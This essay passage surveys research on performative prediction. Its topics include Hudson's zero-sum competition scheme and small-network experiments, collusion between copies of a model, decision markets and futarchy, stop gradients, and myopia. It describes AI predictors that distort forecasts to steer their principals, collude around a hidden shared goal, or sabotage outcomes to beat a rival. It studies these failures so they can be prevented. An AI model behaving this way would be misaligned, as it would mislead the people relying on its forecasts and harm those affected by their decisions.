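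Where a forecast can still influence the outcome, Hudson has suggested another form of competition. One predictor publishes its forecast, and the others respond with forecasts that stay hidden until the outcome occurs. In the hospital's fundraising appeal, announcing that success was certain made the true chance 80%. A second predictor could see that announcement, report 80% and win by 0.04, so the first does best by announcing the fixed point of 60%. This makes the published forecast correct, but not necessarily good for anyone. In the bank run example, competing predictors would have no incentive to choose one of the three correct forecasts over another.

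### Testing the scheme on small networks

To test the scheme in training, Hudson built an artificial decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The principal had randomly generated preferences and combined forecasts optimistically. It was more likely to take actions that looked better, but had some chance of taking every action.

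The models trained on the logarithmic score. The training process also calculated how each change in a forecast would affect the principal's choice, and adjusted the model to exploit that effect. This deliberately built in an incentive to steer the principal, to make the test hard. The experiment does not test whether ordinary training would create such an incentive.

The first experiment compared three ways of training:

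- *No intervention*: the model trained on its own score.
- *Exact competition*: the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts.
- *Competition with dropout*: the model made two slightly different forecasts, each with a different random set of its internal units switched off, and training improved each forecast while holding the other fixed.

Without intervention, the model steered the principal toward predictable actions, so it became the most accurate of the three on the actions the principal took. Its accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply. At that point the principal's outcomes stopped improving, while outcomes for the principals advised by the competing models continued to improve. Both kinds of competition raised accuracy on the chosen actions and across all eight. Their advantage over no intervention was statistically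 significant.

Hudson explains that steering reinforced itself during training. When the model had a poor forecast for an action, it could improve its score by discouraging the principal from taking that action. Training also worked against improvements to the forecast that would make the principal more likely to take the action. The model's forecasts were therefore worst for the actions it steered the principal away from.

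A second experiment began with a model that had already learned to steer. It compared the two forms of competition with a simpler remedy, training that ignored the effect of forecasts on the principal's choice. Exact competition performed about as well as the simpler remedy. Competition with dropout removed the manipulation faster and more completely, and led to better outcomes for the principal.

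It makes sense that exact competition and the simpler remedy performed alike. If a model and its frozen copy make identical forecasts, the difference between their scores is zero for every action, so changing the principal's choice has no immediate effect on the reward. That leaves only the pressure to be accurate, as the simpler remedy does.

Any additional benefit therefore came from the differences between the two dropout forecasts. The reason isn't clear. The preprint suggests that the principal took a wider range of actions during training, while the published paper suggests that the more accurate of the two forecasts gained from having its action chosen. Dropout's advantage over the simpler remedy was statistically significant, but its advantage over exact competition was not.

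The results changed little when Hudson replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, used more than two predictors or trained the models on historical data first. They also held when the principal took only actions of above-median value. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one design choice. But all of them used the same small artificial problem, and none involved a model that could reason about its rival or about how developers were training it.

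### When the predictors know different things

The theorem assumes that all predictors have the same correct beliefs. If one has less information than another, its score no longer cancels the effect of predictability. Suppose the rival has no information and always reports 50%. On the logarithmic scale, an informed predictor ties with it on average on treatment 1, whose true chance is 50%, but beats it by an average of 0.131 on treatment 2, whose true chance is 25%. The informed predictor therefore has an incentive to favor treatment 2.

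If the hospital averages the forecasts, the informed predictor can get it to give treatment 2 by lying. Honest reports produce average recovery forecasts of 50% for treatment 1 and 37.5% for treatment 2. If the informed predictor reports 20% for treatment 1, that average drops to 35%, and the hospital gives treatment 2. The lie raises the predictor's expected score by 0.131 and halves the patient's chance of recovery.

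Under the optimistic rule, the informed predictor can't hide treatment 1, because the hospital will believe the rival's 50%. But the hospital will also believe the rival's 50% for treatment 2, so the two treatments tie. An optimistic principal is vulnerable to its most overconfident adviser. If the rival mistakenly said 55% for treatment 2, the hospital would give that treatment. The informed predictor could prevent this only by exaggerating treatment 1, and it would lose points by doing so, whereas it earns about 0.19 if it stays honest and lets the mistake stand.

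Unequal knowledge also explains the earlier example of the manager choosing between two software developers. The market's forecast was the competing prediction, but it didn't reflect something the trader knew about developer A, so the trader was able to steer the manager toward that developer.

Training might narrow such gaps by pushing a predictor to improve on the kinds of cases where it keeps losing. Nobody has shown how small a gap must be before a predictor stops gaining from steering. With the Brier score, an informed predictor's average margin is the square of its rival's error, so an error of ten percentage points gives a margin of only 0.01. But a capable predictor could still find the cases where its rival's error was largest.

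Private information creates a further problem even if neither predictor has more information overall. Suppose treatment 1 has a 50% chance of success, and a new drug's chance depends on two tests, each equally likely to be good or bad. The drug works 80% of the time if both tests are good, 40% if only one is, and never if both are bad. Each predictor sees the result of one test. A predictor that sees a good result estimates a 60% chance that the drug works, and one that sees a bad result estimates 20%.

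If both predictors report honestly, an optimistic hospital gives the drug whenever either test is good. A predictor with a bad test can therefore reason that the hospital will give the drug only if the other test was good, in which case the drug's true chance of success is 40%. Reporting 40% instead of its honest 20% improves its Brier score by an average of 0.04 whenever the hospital gives the drug. Even if both predictors are honest, the hospital chooses badly when only one test is good, because it gives the drug, with its 40% chance of success, instead of treatment 1.

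Averaging the forecasts would lead to the right choice in this example if both predictors were honest, but they would again have reason to misreport. The hospital would give the drug only if both tests were good, so a predictor with a good test would do better to report just under 80% than its honest forecast of 60%.

The decision causes this problem, since the hospital's choice reveals something about the other predictor's report. Without a decision, subtracting a rival's score doesn't change what a predictor should say. Forecasters can be honest even in some contests where they compete to win. *WOMAC* (2025) gives conditions under which truthful reporting is an equilibrium when experts with private information compete. Broadly, the experts' errors must be symmetric around the truth and follow the same pattern whatever the truth is.

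One possible remedy is to have the predictors announce forecasts repeatedly, so that each learns from the others before the principal decides. Hudson conjectures that some such scheme would bring them to a shared and fully informed belief. But a predictor might lie early to mislead its rivals and gain from their mistakes later. Hudson says in a Manifund project report, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, that private information made no difference in the small experiments, but that a general solution probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions.

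### Copies and collusion

Developers could keep one predictor from knowing more than the other by making a model compete with a copy of itself. The Manifund report recommends this partly because using two dropout versions of one model removes the need to train a second. Both versions have the same information, and neither has a lasting advantage.

But the proof assumes that a predictor treats its rival's report as fixed while it considers changing its own. A model competing against a copy of itself might instead reason that the copy will make the same choice. Both would then earn zero whether they told the truth or lied, so even the incentive to be honest about the chosen action would disappear. Small random differences between the copies wouldn't restore it, because each would be equally likely to earn more.

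In decision theory, a *causal* reasoner counts only the effects of its own report, so it would still see a gain from being honest when its copy lies. An *evidential* reasoner also counts what its choice suggests about the copy's choice, so it sees no such gain. Nobody knows how to ensure that a capable model reasons causally.

Collusion is a related danger. Two predictors that aim only to maximize their scores can't raise their combined reward by cooperating, since it is always zero. But if they share some other goal, they can pursue it together without losing any reward. Suppose both aim to get the patient treatment 2. They can both report 20% for treatment 1 and an honest 25% for treatment 2, and each will get the same reward as if both had been honest. Their only incentive not to collude is that either could gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement.

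That incentive might not have any effect during training. Most training adjusts a model in small steps. If both predictors report 20% for treatment 1, moving one of them to 21% doesn't change the hospital's decision, so training doesn't reinforce the change. The forecast has to rise above 25% before the predictor benefits from honesty. In Hudson's experiments, the principal's choices varied smoothly with the forecasts and every action had some chance of being chosen, so training could reinforce small improvements. A principal that always takes the best-looking action would need some other way to make the models try very different reports.

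Competition can also give a predictor a reason to make its rival wrong, if it can affect the outcome in ways other than forecasting. Suppose one predictor gives an honest 50% for treatment 1, while the other forecasts certain death and then sabotages the treatment. The saboteur's Brier score is then better by 0.25. The theorem doesn't apply to this case because it assumes that the predictors only supply forecasts. A developer would have to enforce that restriction separately.

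### One predictor to recommend and one to forecast

Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a simpler way to use two predictors. The first recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to how good the outcome is. The second forecasts the action's result and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The principal always follows the recommendation.

In the hospital example, the recommender expects twice as much from treatment 1 as from treatment 2, so it recommends treatment 1. The hospital settles on that treatment before the forecaster reports, so the forecaster does best by giving an honest 50%. With three or more outcomes, the forecaster would give the full distribution, which a decision scoring rule alone cannot reliably elicit.

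The main advantage is that the two predictors don't need the same knowledge, since each reports its beliefs honestly even if the other is badly informed. The forecaster can also learn from the recommender's report. But if the recommender sees forecasts for several treatments before it chooses, the forecaster again has a reason to mislead it.

Hudson's main objection is that the principal has to grade outcomes to reward the recommender, while zero-sum scoring does not require this. The same dispute arose over decision scoring rules, and Oesterheld gives the same reply.

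Zero-sum scoring also works for a wider range of preferences. The hospital that would rather toss a coin for a donor organ than choose either patient could not rely on a single paid recommender to suggest the coin toss. With competing predictors, it could compare the forecasts itself and choose the coin toss. Oesterheld accepts this advantage but considers it minor, because he thinks maximising expected value is much more plausible than other ways of choosing.

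A more practical difference arises if the hospital uses the forecast as a safeguard. Suppose it rejects any recommended treatment whose forecast chance of recovery is below 30% and gives treatment 2 instead. The forecaster can then report 20% for treatment 1 so that the hospital gives treatment 2, which is more predictable. In Oesterheld's scheme, the forecast is reliable only because it can't change the decision. To veto a dangerous recommendation based on a forecast, the hospital would need another way to keep the forecaster honest. It could have two forecasters compete, but the veto would then depend on the forecasters having similar knowledge and not colluding.

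## Does a forecast given an action say what the action would cause?

A principal can check a conditional forecast only when it takes the action, and it may act only in the most promising cases. "The chance of success if the company launches its product" can therefore mean two things. The *evidential* reading, written P(success | launch), is the chance of success among the cases in which the company chooses to launch. The *causal* reading, written P(success | do(launch)), is the chance of success if someone imposed a launch, regardless of what the company would have chosen.

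Suppose the company runs a private test on each new product and launches only the products that pass, which half of them do. A product that passes has a 90% chance of success once launched. A product that fails would have a 30% chance. A predictor that knows these figures, but not the test result, should forecast 90% given a launch. If a new chief executive ordered a launch without looking at the test, the chance of success would be

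0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The 90% forecast is honest and scores better than a forecast of 60% would, averaging −0.09 on the Brier scale rather than −0.18. Asking the predictor for the causal figure doesn't help if the company scores the answer on the products it chooses to launch, because 90% would still score best.

The forecast can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the company could instead sell an older product that has a 70% chance of success whatever the test shows.

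| Policy | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| Launch the new product if it passes, otherwise sell the old one | 80% |
| Always sell the old product | 70% |
| Always launch the new product | 60% |

A chief executive who sees forecasts of 90% for the new product and 70% for the old one might order every launch. That would be the worst of the three policies, because the 90% forecast was correct only as long as the company based its launches on its test.

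### When the readings agree

The arrows below show what influences what in the launch example.

```
product quality  →  test result  →  launch
product quality  →  success
launch           →  success
```

A launch and a success are correlated because the launch contributes to the success and because good quality makes both more likely. Statisticians call the second link *confounding*. The evidential reading includes both links, and the causal reading includes only the first.

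The readings agree if nothing that affects the outcome also affects the choice, for example when the company decides by coin toss. They also agree if the forecaster knows everything relevant that the company will use to choose. A forecaster that sees a pass predicts a 90% chance of success and one that sees a failure predicts 30%, and each figure is also the chance of success if someone forced the company to launch that product.

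Boeken and colleagues assume that there is no confounding between action and outcome, and they need this assumption for two reasons. First, a principal that picks the action with the best forecast needs forecasts of what each action would cause. Second, confounding can let a forecast make itself wrong, which conditioning on the action was supposed to prevent. Suppose the company launches a product if it passes the test or if the forecast of success given a launch is above 70%. If the forecast is above 70%, the company launches every product, and 60% succeed. If the forecast is 70% or lower, the company launches only the products that pass the test, and 90% of those succeed. No forecast of success given a launch is therefore correct.

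### Decision markets and futarchy

Economists and bloggers have argued about this problem mostly in connection with the decision markets described earlier. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson dates his first article on these markets to 1999. He soon called their use in government *futarchy*. Voters would choose the government's goals, and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to achieve them.

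A trader who bets on success given a launch gets the money back if there is no launch. If the contract pays $1 on success, the trader therefore breaks even at 90 cents, because the chance of success among actual launches is 90%. No trader can profit by pushing the price down to the causal figure of 60 cents.

Dynomight's 2025 blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares such prices to observational statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin has at most a small effect. The post applies the same reasoning to a market on Tesla's share price if the board's chair, Robyn Denholm, fires Elon Musk. Traders might think that a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they might also have heard a rumour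 that Denholm wants to ruin Musk. If she fired him, the rumour would look more credible, and she might go on to damage Tesla to destroy his wealth. The price given a firing would then be low, even though the firing itself would help the company.

The objection is older than Dynomight's post. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, describes an election in which the choice of president has no effect on whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. The chance of an attack is two in seven whichever candidate someone puts in office. But an attack occurs in one in three of the cases in which one candidate wins and one in four of the cases in which the other wins, so a voter who relied on market prices would wrongly conclude that the choice affects the risk.

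*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld with observing in 2017 that futarchy follows *evidential decision theory*. This theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while *causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. The standard example of their disagreement is Newcomb's problem. Someone who predicts people's choices with 99% accuracy has put $1 million in a closed box if they expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player may also take an open box that holds $1,000. Players who take only the closed box average $990,000, and players who take both average $11,000. Those averages are also the break-even prices in a decision market, so a player who followed the market would take only the closed box. A causal decision theorist would take both, since the contents are already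 fixed and taking the open box adds $1,000 either way.

The result also holds without a market. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that learns to repeat actions that have coincided with good results ends up following evidential decision theory. Similarly, suppose an AI predictor learns from a hospital's records. If doctors gave an aggressive treatment mainly to patients who looked strong, and the records don't mention how strong the patients looked, the predictor will learn the recovery rate of strong patients and may honestly report that rate for a frail patient.

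Philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is right, so Oesterheld's observation is not by itself an objection to futarchy. Hanson took no side when he answered Dynomight in the comments, saying only that the bets and the decision should use the same kind of conditional. But the launch example doesn't depend on that dispute. A chief executive who overrides the test can't treat past launches as evidence about the next one, because the company chose those launches in a different way. An evidential decision theorist who took this into account would also expect 60%.

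### What if the prices make the decision?

If the organiser promises to follow the prices, the decision maker's private knowledge can't influence the choice, so a firing would reveal nothing about Denholm's motives. Dynomight argues that the traders' own knowledge would still cause the same problem. For example, a trader might think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the organiser flips the coin only if the contract's final price is above 50 cents, and otherwise refunds the money. If other traders may know more about the coin, a price above 50 cents suggests that heads is more likely than the trader thought, so the trader should be willing to pay more than 40 cents.

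This can reverse the order of the prices. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price. A trader who expects others to find out the truth about B should pay more for B than for A, because the organiser will flip B if it always lands heads and refund the money if it always lands tails.

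Hudson's difficulty with private information has the same source. In the earlier example of a drug and two tests, a predictor with a bad result believed 20%, its causal estimate, but did better to report 40%, its estimate given that the hospital chose the drug. A principal can get the evidential estimate even if it has no secrets and follows the forecasts exactly, because its choice is evidence of what the other predictors know.

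Dynomight also argues that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the organiser cancels bets on the untaken action. Two traders might agree about what will happen if the price ends high enough for the organiser to act, but disagree about what would happen otherwise. Bets are cancelled if the organiser doesn't act, so both traders expect the same return from every bet, and no payout can lead each of them to bid their own overall estimate. One reader replied that futarchy doesn't need every price to be right if the best action has the highest price.

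The AI researcher Nate Soares defended futarchy on similar grounds in the comments on Dynomight's post. In his example, a market is used to choose a cancer treatment. One option is cutting off the patient's left leg, which is best only if some scans come back a certain way. The chance of that is about one in a hundred. Traders can safely bid up the amputation contract while it has no chance of winning, because they will get their money back unless the scans favour it. But a trader whose own bid would put it in the lead can't assume that somebody else has seen scans that favour amputation, and should sell unless amputation looks best. On this account, the market's choice of action is sound even though its prices for unlikely actions are unreliable. Dynomight accepted that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second to bid.

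*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how the argument moved to Manifold, a prediction market site. Bolton Bailey set up real markets there on the two coins and announced that he would reveal the truth about coin B a day before they closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. By the close, they knew what B was and the prices were correct.

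Dynomight then proposed a version in which the prices can be wrong at the moment of decision. Each day there is a one in 30 chance that the organiser settles the markets at once, and a one in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about B. The markets are therefore equally likely to close before the truth comes out or after it. If B has the higher price, a buyer of B faces these possibilities:

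| What happens | Chance | Value of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The markets close first and the organiser flips B | 50% | 59 cents on average |
| B turns out to be the heads coin, and the organiser flips it | 29.5% | $1 |
| B turns out to be the tails coin | 20.5% | Refund |

The buyer breaks even at about 74 cents, well above the 60 cents for coin A, so half the time the organiser flips the slightly worse coin. The loss here is only one percentage point, but it can be larger. If B had a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its break-even price would be about 62 cents, and the organiser would still prefer it to A when the markets closed early. Soares's argument therefore works only if no news can arrive between the winning bid and the decision. When news might arrive, a trader can bid the worse coin into the lead without expecting to lose money.

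### Hanson's remedies

Hanson accepts that the coin prices are badly biased but denies that this is a fundamental flaw. He calls the problem *decision selection bias*, a term he had already listed among potential problems in his slides for a talk called *Conditional Markets*. The bias arises only when traders set the prices, new information then appears, and the organiser uses that information to decide. He advises avoiding that order.

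One way is to reveal the decision maker's information before anyone forecasts. If the company publishes its test result, the forecast becomes 90% or 30%, and either figure is a sound basis for a decision. Hanson would also let people with inside knowledge trade, so that the price reflects what they know. Revealing the result is easier with an AI predictor, because the company can give it the result without making it public. The approach is harder to use when the decision maker can't put the information into words, as with a doctor's impression that a patient looks frail, or won't disclose it, as with Denholm's supposed grudge.

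The organiser can also shorten the time between forecast and decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests measuring prices over a short period announced in advance, and paying more for information just before that period so that traders don't hold news back. If the organiser doesn't know when it will decide, he suggests running a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. In the coin example, traders would price flipping B now at 59 cents and flipping A now at 60. If the organiser could wait to learn the truth about B at no cost, waiting would be worth about 84 cents, because the organiser would flip B if it was the heads coin and A if not. The prices would then correctly favour waiting. This approach requires many markets instead of one, and each needs enough informed traders.

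It is less clear how often the bias matters. Hanson describes a board that knows exactly what the company's shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The share price given that the chief executive stays is higher than the price given that the chief executive goes, even though, on the traders' information, the company should dump the chief executive. Hanson built this as a worst case, and concludes from drawings of other ranges that such reversals are rare. But the drawings vary how the two share values are related, so they can't show how often real boards know something that traders don't.

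*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues, more pessimistically, that traders will routinely use decision markets to bet on how well an organisation will do in general. Policies that happen to coincide with good times then get high prices, and the organisation bears the cost of adopting them while the traders profit.

### What random choice can and cannot show

Random choice, which helped make predictors honest in the earlier schemes, also breaks the link between the decision maker's information and the action. But a principal that wants the causal figure has to count only the cases decided at random. Suppose the company follows its test 95% of the time and tosses a coin the other 5%. Most launches are still of products that passed, so the honest forecast given a launch falls only from 90% to 88.5%. If the bets count only when the coin decides, the forecast becomes 60%, which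 is the causal figure.

Hanson's own proposal includes random decisions. An organisation would roll two dice and, if both came up one, toss a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders would bet on what happens in those cases. The prices would then estimate what each option would cause, but a bet on either option would count only one time in 72, and never when the prices influenced the decision. Because bets would so rarely count, traders would have less reason to do research.

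Dividing the score by the chance of the action can also recover the causal figure, if that chance reflects everything the company knew. Suppose the company launches 95% of the products that pass and 5% of those that fail, which amounts to half of all its products. The best report is 87% if the company divides every score by one-half, but it is 60%, the causal figure, if the company divides by 0.95 for products that pass and by 0.05 for products that fail.

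Because skipping a good change does less harm than making a bad one, Hanson also suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens with a change might still be biased. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be limited to the random rejections. In the launch example they would, because otherwise most of the products the company doesn't launch would be ones that failed the test. With that limit, the company could fairly compare launching with not launching for products that pass, but it would learn nothing about products that fail, so it couldn't decide whether the test is worth following.

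### Pessimistic forecasts that nobody tests

A forecast can also keep an action from being tried when nobody is lying or has private information. Suppose the hospital's predictor sincerely believes that treatment 1 works 20% of the time, as the earlier predictor falsely reported, when the true rate is 50%. The hospital again gives everyone treatment 2, the results match the forecast for that treatment, and nothing corrects the belief about treatment 1.

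Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, found this failure in a theoretical model of reasoning. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among simple programs. In Garrabrant's example, an agent can take $5 or $10 and uses a logical inductor to forecast how well it will do in each case. One trader, which holds most of the market's wealth, bets that taking $5 will bring $5 and that taking $10 will bring nothing, so the agent takes $5. The trader's bets about $5 were right and its bets about $10 are void, so it loses no money and can make the same bets next time. The agent can therefore keep taking $5 forever.

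Garrabrant proves that such a logical inductor exists, but doesn't prove that a typical one would behave this way. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat pointed out in the comments that a logical inductor solves this problem if it respects the rules of logic at every step and gives probability one to whatever it has already proved. This only works if the agent can prove what $10 is worth, and a hospital can't prove what a treatment will do. The hospital could use the optimistic rule, which would let a single better-informed predictor get treatment 1 tried, but this doesn't help if every predictor shares the mistake.

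Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action solves the $5 and $10 problem, because the trader then loses money on its false bets. Garrabrant warns that a random action could be disastrous, and that an action taken at random may not have the same results as one the agent chooses.

To show the second drawback, he changes the rewards so that the agent also gains from being expected to take $5. It receives the amount it takes plus $100 times the probability that the logical inductor gave to its taking $5. An agent that almost always took $5 would earn about $105 per trial, and one that almost always took $10 would earn about $10. But the logical inductor can't foresee the random trials. In each of them, the probability is already fixed when the agent acts, so taking $10 earns $5 more. The agent learns from these trials to take $10, and ends up earning about $10 per trial instead of about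 $105.

The trials gave the agent a correct answer to the causal question. Dynomight wants that answer from a market, but it is the wrong one for Garrabrant's purposes. A hospital could face a milder version of Garrabrant's problem if surgeons prepare less carefully for randomly assigned operations than for ones they choose. Random trials would then understate how well an operation works when surgeons choose it.

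## Does training give a model reason to steer the world with its forecasts?

Scoring theory assumes that a predictor works out which report will score highest and gives it. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers in small steps, in whatever direction would have improved its past answers. This doesn't directly give the model the aim of maximising its score, and the resulting model might work in many different ways. Hubinger and colleagues list things that a large language model could turn out to be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, and an agent that tries to maximise its predictive accuracy over the long run. A trained model therefore won't necessarily do what its scoring rule rewards, whether that is steering or honesty.

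Training does push models in some directions more than others, though. Whether it pushes them toward steering the world depends on how the training method uses scores to adjust the model.

### Splitting the gradient

In the hospital's fundraising appeal, announcing a chance p makes the true chance of success f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 60%, and the forecast with the best average Brier score is 100%. Most neural networks learn by following a *gradient*, which measures how fast the score changes as the model's output changes. Raising the forecast slightly changes the average score in two ways. It moves the forecast closer to the true chance or further from it, and it also moves the true chance, because donors respond. The gradient is the sum of a term for each effect:

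accuracy term: 2(f(p) − p) = 0.6 − p

influence term: 0.5 × (2p − 1) = p − 0.5

In the influence term, 0.5 is the strength of the donors' response, and 2p − 1 is the rate at which the score improves as success becomes more likely. That rate is positive when the forecast is above 50%, because the forecast then favours success, and negative when the forecast is below 50%.

| Announced chance | Accuracy term | Influence term | Whole gradient |
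|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A method that follows only the accuracy term raises forecasts below 60% and lowers forecasts above it, so it settles on 60%, the honest forecast. If the method follows the whole gradient instead, it keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 100%. For the less popular appeal, where the true chance was 0.2 + 0.5p, the whole gradient is −0.1 at every forecast, so following it lowers the forecast to zero.

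Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study methods that leave out the influence term. A stop gradient is a command that makes machine-learning software treat a quantity as fixed when computing an adjustment. They show that under a strictly proper rule, apart from some degenerate cases, the accuracy term is zero only at a fixed point. A model that follows this term alone can therefore settle only on a forecast that stays correct once announced.

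### Which methods include the influence term

When developers train a model on historical records, the outcomes happened before the model made any forecasts. Its forecasts can't change them, so the influence term is zero whatever the method. This applies to both language model pre-training and reinforcement learning on questions whose answers are already known. The methods differ once people publish the model's forecasts before the outcomes occur.

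| Training method | Outcomes already known | Outcomes that follow publication |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on recorded outcomes | Accuracy only | Accuracy only |
| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy only | Accuracy and influence |
| Keeping the models with the best scores | Accuracy only | Accuracy and influence |

Suppose the hospital announces 80%, the appeal fails, and the developers record a 0. Supervised training calculates how the score against that 0 would have changed if the forecast had been slightly lower, but leaves out the donors whom a lower forecast would have discouraged. Over many appeals, the adjustments average out to the accuracy term, so online training of this kind leads to a forecast of 60%.

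Refitting the whole model to each new batch of results has the same effect. A forecast of 90% produces a success rate of 75%, which becomes the next forecast and produces 67.5%. Each round halves the distance to 60%. Treutlein and Hudson note that this process always converges if the true chance moves by less than the forecast does.

If several forecasts would be correct, the one a model ends up with depends on where it starts. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all correct. If the influence curve crosses the diagonal at each of them, a model that starts just below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts just above it drifts up to 90%. Training is not biased toward the bank's survival or its collapse.

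If no forecast is correct, training can't settle. In the intensive-care example, patients got extra care only if their forecast risk of death was above 70%, and that care would cut their risk from 90% to 20%. Supervised updates therefore raise any forecast at or below 70% and lower any forecast above it. With small updates, the forecast hovers around the cut-off and about 29% of these patients get extra care. Maximising the score is worse for patients, because it leads to a forecast of exactly 70% and no extra care for anyone.

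In reinforcement learning, the model tries various outputs, and training makes the ones that earned higher rewards more likely. It doesn't consider how the score would have changed against a fixed outcome. If the model announces 60% for some appeals and 70% for others, its scores average −0.24 at 60% and −0.23 at 70%. The 70% forecast scores better because it brings in more donors, so training reinforces it. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such *policy-gradient* methods aim for the best-scoring forecast. *Q-learning* does too, since it estimates the average score for each possible announcement and picks the one with the highest estimate.

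The push is weak in this example. Single scores vary so much by chance that the developers would need about 1,800 appeals at each forecast before a difference of 0.01 reached two standard errors. A model that makes millions of similar forecasts would easily generate that much data.

Selection among models can bring the influence term back even if developers trained every model without it. Suppose two companies sell forecasts to different hospitals, and one always announces 60% while the other always announces 100%. Hospitals that compare Brier scores will prefer the second company, which averages −0.20, to the first, which averages −0.24. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of an automatic search for the learning algorithm with the best total score. Such a search favours algorithms that exploit their influence. The concern goes back to a 2020 paper on hidden incentives by David Krueger,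 Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike.

Hospitals could avoid this by comparing companies' *regret*, which is how much better another forecast would have scored on the outcomes that occurred. When a company announces 100%, 80% of its appeals succeed. A forecast of 80% would have averaged −0.16 on those appeals, so the company's regret is 0.04 per appeal. The honest company has no regret, although its scores are worse. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under some technical conditions, a predictor's average regret shrinks to zero if and only if its average error does. But if regret also counted the outcomes that other forecasts would have brought about, the honest company would have a regret of 0.04 for failing to announce 100%.

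Another option is to give each model less influence. Suppose the hospital publishes the average of ten models' forecasts and rewards each model for its own Brier score. When one model changes its forecast, the published figure then moves by only a tenth as much. In equilibrium each model reports about 61.1% when the true chance is about 60.6%, whereas a single score-maximising model was wrong by 20 points. In general, Treutlein and Hudson's limit on a forecaster's error shrinks in proportion to the forecaster's share of the published figure. The result assumes that each forecaster treats the others' reports as fixed, which ten copies of one model might not do.

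### Steering that training never rewarded

Hudson identifies four ways in which a model could come to steer even though nobody set out to train it on the influence term:

- The model searches through possible forecasts and gives the one with the best expected score. Developers might build in the search, or the model might learn to do it.
- Something other than gradient training selects models, such as a contest between many versions or competition between companies.
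- The model trains only on historical data, and people then use it where it knows that its forecasts affect events.
- Developers create powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients.

Historical data can't rule out a learned search. Suppose developers train three models on old appeals for which nobody published a forecast, and 40% of those appeals succeeded. All three models learn to forecast 40% and earn the same score. But they have learned different procedures, and their forecasts differ once a hospital starts publishing them.

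| What the model has learned to report | Published forecast | True chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The chance if nobody reads the forecast | 40% | 50% |
| The chance it believes once the forecast is public | 60% | 60% |
| The forecast that will score best | 100% | 80% |

On the old appeals, forecasting the true chance scores best, so the third procedure works as well there as the other two. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the three procedures.

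Treutlein and Hudson think training on historical data could well produce the second procedure. A model may learn an accurate picture of the world and how to match its forecasts to that picture, but it gains nothing on historical data by learning to change the world. When people start reading its forecasts, such a model might first arrive at 40%, then calculate that announcing 40% would raise the chance to 50%, that announcing 50% would raise it to 55%, and so on until it reached 60%.

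This is an argument about what training rewards, not empirical evidence of what models do. Hudson's small networks don't provide that evidence either, because Hudson deliberately included the influence term in their training. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a predictor that looks for a fixed point may affect the world while finding one. They consider it safest to ask predictors only about things that the forecasts can't influence.

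### Which kinds of steering myopia prevents

Researchers often hope to avoid steering by making predictors myopic, but myopia can mean several things. Suppose the hospital holds one appeal in January and another in June, and donors respond to forecasts the same way each time. Suppose also that if the model announced in January that the appeal was certain to fail, this would damage the hospital's reputation so badly that the June appeal would be certain to fail too.

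| What the model maximises | January forecast | Average January score | Average June score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for the present answer | 100% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| The total score for both answers | 0% | −0.30 | 0 |
| The score for the present answer, with the true chance held fixed | 60% | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The strictest limit on the reward is to count only the score for the present answer. Hubinger and colleagues call a model rewarded this way a myopic predictor. Such a model won't give a bad forecast in January to make June easier to predict. It will still announce 100% in January, because its present score depends on whether the January appeal succeeds, which the announcement affects. So even a myopic predictor has a reason to influence events up to the outcome that determines its score.

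A looser limit is to count every score within an *episode*, a stretch of activity with a fixed end. If the episode ends in May, the model has no reason to accept a worse score on its January forecast, but if it ends in July, announcing 0% in January raises the model's total score. The developers must therefore end the episode early enough to exclude dangerous plans, yet late enough for the outcomes to occur.

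A model could also count its scores on all questions but ignore how its present answer affects later ones. It would behave like the model in the first row of the table. It would not ruin the June appeal on purpose, but it would not be indifferent to the appeal it was forecasting at the time.

To get 60%, the model must also hold the true chance fixed when it chooses its forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls a predictor *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its forecast when choosing it, and describes this as a form of partial agency. The model can still know how donors will respond, but it doesn't choose an announcement to produce that response.

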